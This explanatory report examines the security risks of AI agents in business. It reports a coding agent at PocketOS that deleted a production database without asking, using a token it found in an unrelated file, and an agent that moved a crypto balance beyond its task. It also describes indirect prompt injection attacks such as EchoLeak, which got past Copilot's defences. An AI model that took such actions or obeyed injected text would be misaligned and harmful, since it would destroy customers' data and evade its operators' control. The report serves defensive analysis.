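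PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding product, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

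Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, a command to delete a volume and the volume's ID. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

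The backups Crane knew about were in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The most recent copy he could find elsewhere was three months old, and PocketOS restored its service from that. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

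When Crane published his post, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing three months of data. Railway later recovered it. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes from when he and Crane got in touch. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of problems such as hardware failure. The agent's request had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems.

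Several accounts still describe a permanent loss. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which software generated from news coverage, lists significant data loss. A month after the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) wrote in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data-security company Cyera, that some recent data was gone for good. Crane's later account of the recovery is more credible, because Crane had publicly attacked Railway and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the data as restored "apparently in full". In either case, PocketOS's customers had lost more than a day of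 normal business.

### The agent's error and the infrastructure's design

The agent treated deletion as a fix for a login problem, used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and did not check whether staging and production shared the volume. Cooper described a different failure, in which the agent was "granted" a token with full permissions, but according to Crane it found the token in a file.

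When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This explanation, which much of the press coverage called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover deleting a storage volume at a hosting company. Crane mentions other project rules that may have covered it, but nobody can write a prohibition for every harmful command an agent might find.

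The mistake became an outage because Railway carried out deletion commands from programs at once, while its dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway's staff already knew this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions by programs and now also delays the deletion of backups.

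Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit one, so every token could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. They may partly be talking about different limits. Railway's workspace and project tokens restrict where a program can act, whereas Crane wanted to restrict what the program could do, for example by letting it manage domains but not delete storage. Abdelwahab does not describe that kind of limit for ordinary tokens, so a project token for managing PocketOS's live domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

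PocketOS also contributed. It left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and its only other usable backup was three months old. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which is plausible given Railway's admission.

Changing any one of these conditions would have reduced the damage, even if the agent had made the same mistake. If the token had covered only domains, the request would have failed. A 48-hour delay on deletion would have let Crane reverse it that afternoon. If a copy from the previous night had been stored elsewhere, he would have lost hours of bookings instead of months. In the formula for expected loss, the agent's choice was the failure, while the token, the instant deletion and the backups determined whether it led to harm and how severe that harm was. A tired engineer with the same token could have caused the same outage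 by entering the wrong volume number.

The recovery also depended on what the agent deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had deleted part of the contents of a live database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. If the PocketOS agent had found the database password, it could have emptied the database without deleting the volume, and Railway's disaster backups might not have helped.

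### Other reports of accidental deletion

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had been lost. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, so editors can rebuild the season.

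TV4 disputes the agent's role. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that its investigation had blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of the investigation private. Giving an agent too much access would also be a human factor, so the two versions may conflict less than they seem to, but it remains unconfirmed that an agent deleted the edit. As with PocketOS, the backups mattered more than the deletion. TV4's programme director said that Mastiff's backup system had failed, and nobody has reported a second copy like Railway's.

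Halamish and Tokarev tried to count such incidents. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online threads about software failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage involving agents in businesses, of which they say 188 involved no outside attacker. They classified 65 incidents as deletion and code destruction, most of them involving coding agents.

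In some of these cases, the agent clearly had access to more than its task required. One user reported that he asked Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and the agent moved nearly all of the available balance, about $1,446 in a dollar-linked currency, from one of his accounts to another. In another case, an Amazon coding agent working on a fault reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live environment, which took a cost-analysis service offline for about 13 hours.

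The total is less reliable than the examples. Cyera, which sells protection against this kind of damage, published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series of posts promoting its Agent Guardian product. The study's three categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases rest on a single user's complaint to a software company. One of the study's examples is a customer-service chatbot whose records were in a badly configured database, a problem that may not have involved any action by an agent. The PocketOS entry also repeats a loss that Crane had already reported as reversed.

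The study found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise. More businesses were using coding agents by then, and more people may have been reporting their mistakes, so the rise does not mean that each agent had become more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev argue, probably correctly, that companies keep many incidents quiet. Without a count of agents in use, nobody can calculate an incident rate from the 188 cases.

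### Whether this is ordinary access management

A security engineer could reasonably object that none of this is new, since companies have spent decades limiting tokens, keeping passwords out of files and storing backups separately. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent-inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance* concludes from Cyera's cases that governing AI is already a problem of identity and access. The PocketOS case fits this view well because, as Abdelwahab points out, Railway's system accepted the agent's request just as it would have accepted one from an ordinary deployment script.

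The objection is right about the weaknesses but underrates how much more they matter when an agent is involved. A script that manages web domains with an all-powerful token won't delete a database unless someone programs it to. The excess permission can sit unused for years, and the main danger is that someone will steal the token. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may use the excess permission while trying to complete a harmless task. Employees have excess permissions too, but someone who works with a live database every day usually knows which database is live and has reason to be careful with it. Abdelwahab argues that agents often lack this awareness and tend to keep going after a mistake. He offers no data for this, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent's part, but the PocketOS agent did confuse the two environments.

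Standard connectors can give agents narrower access than the scripts and stored tokens they replace. A company that replaced one account-wide token with three narrow connectors would have more connections, but its agents could reach less. With Railway's own MCP server, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The server issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. Such a server can also record all of an agent's calls in one place, whereas a log of requests made with a shared token may not show who or what sent them.

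An agent with a fixed set of tools can still go rogue, although Abdelwahab says this is impossible. If the set includes a delete function, the agent can delete the wrong thing. A connector also restricts an agent only when the agent goes through it. The PocketOS agent could run commands on a computer, so it sent its request straight to Railway's general programming interface.

Stein's data suggest that this arrangement will become more common. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act. Stein notes that general-purpose tools are harder to govern, because a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, while a browser can download either a file the agent needs or malware. Giving the retailer's refund agent a payment connector limited to refunds would reduce the agent's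 reach only if it could not find a broader payment token on the same machine.

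## Attacks through connected software

The PocketOS agent accidentally found a token with unrestricted access. An outsider can look for that kind of access deliberately, and each connection a business makes for its agent is another place to look. For example, the refund agent's inbox lets customers request refunds, but it also lets anyone with an email address send text to a program that can issue payments.

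An attacker might hide instructions in material the agent reads, exploiting a weakness of language models. They might also steal the credentials that a connected service stores and use them without involving the agent. An attacker who takes control of a connector can both mislead the agent and copy whatever passes through the connector.

Attacks also tend to cost more than accidents. The refund agent's ordinary errors average $50 because they fall on whichever requests it misjudges. An attacker chooses the target and can go after the whole customer list, which is worth far more than a typical refund.

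### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Suppose a customer's refund request includes a paragraph addressed to the agent, claiming that the retailer has already approved a larger payment. A clerk would recognise this as the customer's attempt to get more money, but the agent receives it in the same context as the retailer's own instructions and may act on it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't deal with the agent directly, but writes something it will later read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same injection that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run unauthorised code, leak data or do something irreversible.

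Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the database may run part of that text as a command. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as data, but the model has no separate mechanism for handling data and may still follow instructions in it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way careful programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

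Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security start-up Aim Security, is more hopeful. He agrees that the basic flaw is the mixing of trusted and untrusted material, but he told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that better models or compulsory controls in the surrounding software could separate the two. The companies that build agents had not claimed such a solution by the following year. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all language models, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from August, advises companies to assume that anything an agent retrieves is untrusted. Neither company has much reason to exaggerate the problem, although OpenAI's advice leaves much of the work to its customers.

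### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called this kind of failure the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote it.

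The compiler had permission to change that file, but the user did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the user and the company and had no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler permission over the directory. The refund agent could become dangerous in the same way. While it can only read complaints and draft replies for a clerk, an attacker gains little by misleading it. Once the retailer connects it to the payment system, an attacker has more to gain, even if nobody changes the model or its instructions.

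Hardy's remedy was to join each permission to the thing it applies to. The user would hand the compiler a file together with the right to write to it, and the compiler would use only that right when writing the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not pass that right to the compiler, so the compiler could not write the output there.

An agent makes the problem worse in two ways. Text in an email can propose any action with any of the agent's tools, while the Tymshare user could change only the name of a file. Also, once its programmers gave it a way to use the correct authority, the compiler would have done so every time, but no programmer can guarantee that a model will. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises businesses to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call, and to find another approach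 if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams that can search the emails and files its user has permission to open. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's confidential data by sending one of its employees an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with internal documents, the instructions could make Copilot include confidential details in its answer. The employee's software would then send those details to the attacker as it displayed the answer, without the employee clicking anything.

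Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this, and that it took so long partly because Aim had to explain a new kind of vulnerability to the right teams. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the score in the American government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

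*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, which gives some idea of how many the flaw could have exposed. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling the flaw the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in live use. Researchers demonstrated the flaw, and no criminal use of it is known. The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also lists 14 earlier examples of similar flaws, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

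Aim got past three of Microsoft's defences: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which the display could load images. Copilot could not send an email by itself, so an administrator who checked its list of tools would probably have concluded that it could not send data out.

A company may not detect such a leak from its own network either. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. The agent ran on the provider's computers, so the request carrying the stolen data could bypass the victim's browser and the monitoring software on company machines. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. This case also has no known victims.

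Microsoft has since disclosed more Copilot flaws that could leak information, including CVE-2026-42824 and CVE-2026-26129, and says it has fully mitigated both. It classes the first as command injection, a broad category that predates language models, so the flaw may not have involved a prompt.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Almost all the vendors in his list of cases fixed their products promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. A business that combines connectors from several suppliers has no vendor to block that route for it. A single connector can also combine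 all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public comments from strangers, access private code and publish changes where strangers could see them.

The refund agent meets all three parts of Willison's condition because it reads emails from strangers, can open customer records and can send email. A customer could also trick it into paying her $500, which the condition doesn't cover because she would be stealing money without taking any data.

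Meta's rule of two, published in October 2025, covers both kinds of theft. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must operate under human supervision or some other reliable check.

| What the retailer gives up | How it would work | Main cost |
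|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Customers choose an order and a reason from a form, with no space to write. | Customers can't explain unusual problems. |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent cannot open orders, customer records or the payment system. | The agent can only answer general questions about the returns policy. |
| Unsupervised changes and messages | A clerk approves every payment and email. | At two minutes per request, clerks spend about 67 hours a day on approvals. |

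The form is the most practical of these for a high-volume service. But if 30% of customers had problems that did not fit the form, the agent would complete only 1,400 of the 2,000 daily requests, and clerks would have to handle the other 600. Most of those would be the cases that made the retailer want an agent instead of a script.

The rule is also harder to satisfy than it looks. EchoLeak showed that an agent can have a way to send data out that its deployer does not know about. Meta's limit applies only within one session, but the refund agent reads notes it wrote in earlier sessions. A sentence from a hostile email could reappear months later in one of those notes, and the session would seem to contain only the retailer's own data. To prevent this, the retailer would have to record the source of each note and treat anything derived from a customer's words as untrusted indefinitely.

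Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also says the rule does not address ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, and the rule would not necessarily have stopped it.

### Filtering the text or restricting the agent

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following hidden instructions. Developers can train it to prioritise the deployer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or run a classifier that screens outside text for attacks before it reaches the model. With these methods, the agent still completes almost as many tasks. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails, the refund agent would pass 20 extra requests a day to a clerk and settle the rest as usual.

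Defenses against prompt injection leave gaps of unknown size. David C accepts that marking outside text can make injection harder but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

Other defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and they limit what it can then do. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening a customer's email, the refund agent could see only her orders, refund only the card she had used, pay no more than she had paid and write only to her address. The harness and the payment system would enforce those limits. This is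 close to Hardy's remedy, since the customer can give the agent only the authority she already has. It works only if the retailer verifies her identity independently of the email's claims, for example through a login.

An injection could still get her a $50 refund she did not deserve, but it could not get her another customer's address. The restriction would also block some legitimate requests, such as a refund for someone whose card has expired or who received the kettle as a gift. If those made up 5% of the total, the agent would complete 1,900 requests a day, 500 more than with the form on these invented figures. Customers could also still describe their problems in their own words.

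The retailer could go further by dividing the work between two models. The first, with no access to tools, would read the email and fill in a few fixed fields, such as the order number and the reason for the return. The second would have the tools but receive only those fields. A dishonest customer could still give a false reason, but her paragraph of instructions would never reach the model that makes payments. The second model would also miss details that did not fit the fields, so the retailer would lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

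OpenAI's guide applies similar reasoning to a coding agent that reads a file containing instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. It describes instructions to the model as a weak defence and recommends rules in the code repository that would block both changes. The agent might still waste time or propose something harmful, but it could not deploy it.

A business can use both filters, which make a successful attack less likely, and restrictions, which reduce the harm it can do. If the business can do only one well, restrictions are the safer choice for an agent that handles money or private records, because the business can test whether the payment system rejects an excessive refund but cannot test a filter against every sentence a stranger might write.

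### Repeated attempts

A vendor might reply that its model now resists nearly all injections, so the remaining risk is small. Willison notes that sellers of protective software often claim to catch "95% of attacks", which he considers a failing grade in web security. Suppose the claim is true and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If p is the chance per attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

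1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An email costs almost nothing to send, and a hundred more would hardly stand out among 2,000 refund requests a day. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the success rate when a buyer compares test results. If one vendor reports a 1% success rate per attempt and another reports 63% within a hundred attempts, their products may be equally secure.

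Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of the same email will probably all fail if the first one does, so repetition may achieve less than the formula predicts. A capable attacker will change the wording after each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work. Failures can also alert the defender, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason. But an attacker who can buy the same product can test attacks on it without alerting the target. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked before they had a reliable way to attack it.

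A low attack success rate is reassuring when each successful attack does little damage. If the refund agent can refund only what a customer paid for her own order, an attacker who succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts gains about $250 and needs real orders to do it. But if the agent can email the customer list to anyone, a single successful attack may expose the whole list.

### Stolen tokens

None of these defences would have helped the companies affected by the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, and Drift is its AI chat agent. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, and Drift's systems stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

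According to Salesloft, as reported by SecurityWeek, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. With these tokens, they did not need to deceive the agent. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's security investigators, describes how the attackers used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. On 9 August they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

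Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google initially described the thefts as limited to the Salesforce connection, but on 28 August it told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The link between Salesforce and Salesloft was restored on 7 September.

Estimates of the scale differ widely. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed being affected. The higher figure may include companies that lost nothing important, and the lower one excludes affected companies that did not say so publicly.

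Salesforce's core software had no flaw, and it accepted the requests because the tokens were valid. A more reliable model in Drift would not have prevented the theft. The same theft could have happened at any supplier that held tokens for hundreds of customers, with or without an AI product. Agents add to the danger because they are more useful when they can reach more systems, so their suppliers store more tokens. A deployer can reduce its exposure by using tokens that expire quickly or work only from approved machines, and by checking what a supplier's token can read. For example, a chat agent that books sales meetings may not need the full history of customer complaints.

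### Connectors under an attacker's control

A connector, such as an MCP server, handles the agent's requests and the data that comes back, so whoever controls it can copy or alter both. It also supplies text that the model reads, including descriptions of the connector's tools. The operator of a malicious server could use those descriptions to influence how the agent uses tools from legitimate suppliers.

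A connector that was safe when staff approved it can become dangerous later. If criminals broke into the supplier portal that the retailer connected in December and then forgot, they could use the connection to send the refund agent false claim decisions or hidden instructions. An update to a connector could do the same. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies review new capabilities and updates as well as the original connection. These reviews take time and may delay security fixes, but one approval is not enough when the software's owner can change it at any time.

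A 2026 case involving Cline, an AI coding tool, shows how an attacker can combine these methods. This account comes from a summary on AgentWiki, an anonymous wiki that cites a post by Willison, so the details may be unreliable. Cline's developers reportedly used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report, used the agent to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and released a malicious version that compromised anyone who installed it.

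## Cascading failures

A mistake can spread as widely as the malicious version of Cline did. A cascading failure starts in one component and causes failures in others that depend on it. An agent can start a cascade, pass one on or stop working because of one.

People use "cascading failure" loosely for three patterns that need different remedies. Errors can compound within one agent's task, as when a wrong order number at the start spoils everything the agent does afterwards. An error can also spread between systems, as when an agent writes a false note in a customer's record and other software acts on it. Finally, several systems can fail together because they share a fault or a supplier, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Cutting the connections between systems does not help in this case, because no system causes another to fail.

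### Errors along one agent's steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting n steps in a row right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that chance falls from about 90% for ten steps to about 37% for 100 steps. If a check finds and repairs 80% of errors before the next step, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises to about 82%.

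| Steps in the task | No errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |

The refund agent's error rate is low partly because its task is short. It gets 1% of its five-step cases wrong, which implies an accuracy of about 99.8% per step. If its accuracy per step stayed the same on 100-step jobs, such as reconciling a month of supplier claims, about 18% of those jobs would contain an error.

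Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a supplier's price list will probably make several mistakes as a result. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step and so averages one error per 100-step job, but its errors come in clusters of ten. Then 90% of its jobs contain no errors, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. The jobs that do go wrong contain more errors, and they may be harder to repair because the errors are consistent with one another.

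The calculation also treats every wrong step as equally serious. An agent that opens the wrong order may see an unfamiliar name, search again and lose only a few seconds. But an agent cannot undo a mistaken email to a customer, so a check counts towards the 80% only if it happens before the agent sends the email.

### Errors that spread between systems

An agent that writes a mistake to a shared record can pass it to every system that reads the record. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) includes this in its list of hazards from agents, describing it as inaccurate information that goes uncorrected and leads to further errors.

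Suppose the refund agent wrongly notes that a customer makes repeated false claims, and five other systems read her record. They might include the loyalty scheme, the call centre's agent and a program that decides who may pay on credit. Each has a 50% chance of acting on the note and creating a faulty record of its own, and there is a 70% chance that the company's checks miss the error. On average, the note then produces:

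5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 new faulty records

If five more systems read each of those records under the same conditions, the fourth round alone adds about nine faulty records, and the total passes 20. With better checks that miss only 30% of errors, the average falls to 5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.75, new faulty records for each existing one. Each round is then smaller than the one before, and the error stops spreading after producing about three more faulty records.

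The turning point is an average of one, which the retailer in this example would reach if its checks caught 60% of errors. It could also get below one with its original checks by letting only two systems read the note, since 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. Epidemiologists use the same kind of calculation for infections, and it has the same weaknesses here. It treats all systems as alike and assumes a new set of readers in every round, although a real company has a limited number of systems. Even when the average is below one, a single copy of the error in the credit program could be enough to refuse a good customer.

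*From Spark to Fire* applies a similar model to language-model agents that exchange messages. In the simplified version from *From Spark to Fire* (2026), the number of agents holding an error grows at first if:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection and δ is the rate at which agents recover from it. The term ρ(A) is calculated from the map of which agents can message which others, and it generally rises as the connections become denser. The model's curves closely followed the growth of errors in groups with several layouts, including a star, a chain and a mesh. Errors quickly saturated groups with many connections or a central hub, and built up more slowly in decentralised conversation. However, the researchers fitted the model to each layout separately, so the close match is better evidence that the model can describe these groups than that it could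 predict how an error would move through a retailer's software.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the provider updates the model behind the refund agent, and the new version misreads a clause in the returns policy. The agent then mishandles every request that involves the clause, though no request has affected another.

When errors share a cause, the worst day can cost far more even if the average error rate stays the same. The refund agent's scattered errors cost about $1,000 a day. If the agent decided every case correctly for 99 days and got all 2,000 wrong on the hundredth, it would still be wrong 1% of the time, but that day's errors would cost $100,000. The failure would also be easier to notice, because anyone who checked a handful of that day's cases would find it.

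The same update would reach every other company that uses the model. Stein warns that all agents built on a widely used model inherit its faults, and that one bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Some regulators already monitor how heavily critical organisations depend on a few language models.

A shared model can also make review less effective. If the retailer has a second agent review the first one's decisions using the same model, the reviewer may misread the policy in the same way. A reviewer that catches 80% of scattered errors might catch almost none of these shared ones. A model from another provider would help to the extent that its mistakes differ. The retailer would have to test this, since two providers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

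### Experiments with teams of agents

Some products divide a task among several agents, and researchers have tested whether this spreads errors or catches them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six tests covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller share of computing than an agent working alone.

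| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also talk among themselves | 45.2% | 5.1 |
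| Centralised | A lead agent directs the others and checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues define the error factor, which is 17.2 for independent teams, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produced while working. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. For completed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table suggest that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and that decentralised teams failed slightly less often than single agents.

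Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features such as efficiency, the error factor had no statistically significant effect on success (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence either way, because they used one constant factor for each arrangement across all six tests, leaving only five values to compare. The independent arrangement is also an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately left out any comparison of answers to isolate the effect of working in parallel. A business could add such a comparison cheaply.

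The type of task mattered more than the number of agents. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents at Minecraft planning, because each step depended on the one before and the agents used up their budgets on messages. On office tasks, which are closest to the refund agent's work, teams did between 11% worse and 6% better.

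*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate the effect of a checking agent. Suppose three agents each handle one part of a supplier claim, each is wrong 1% of the time, and any uncorrected error spoils the claim. If errors are independent, about 3% of claims (1 − 0.99³) go wrong. The paper proves that this rate can never exceed one agent's error rate multiplied by the number of agents, which here is 3%. A single agent doing all three parts with the same accuracy would also spoil about 3% of claims, so dividing the work adds no risk in this example. If a lead agent catches 80% of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 0.6%.

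A lead agent can also make things worse. The star-shaped groups in *From Spark to Fire* saturated with errors quickly, whereas centralised teams had the lowest error factor in Kim and colleagues' study. This is probably because a central agent can stop an error if it checks each report, but passes the error to everyone at once if it repeats what it receives. In Kim and colleagues' study, agents' failures to use information they already had fell from 15.8–25.2% with single agents to 8.3% in centralised teams. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules, had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%.

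In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure in such teams by studying 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of agents' work. They also assembled a dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of more than 200 traces, about 42% of failures concerned the specification people gave the agents, such as ambiguous instructions, 37% arose between agents, and 21% involved poor checking of the results. These are shares of observed failures, so they don't indicate how often a business's agents would fail.

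Later work traces how errors get past other agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares its own case studies with Cemri and colleagues' categories. In one case, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and later agents gave a confident figure without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding reviewers can therefore eliminate right answers as well as wrong ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy, based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. That sample suits the study of how errors spread, but it leaves out cases where agents corrected a mistake in time.

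### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. Large accidents in these systems usually start with something trivial, and a safety device can add to the complexity that causes them.

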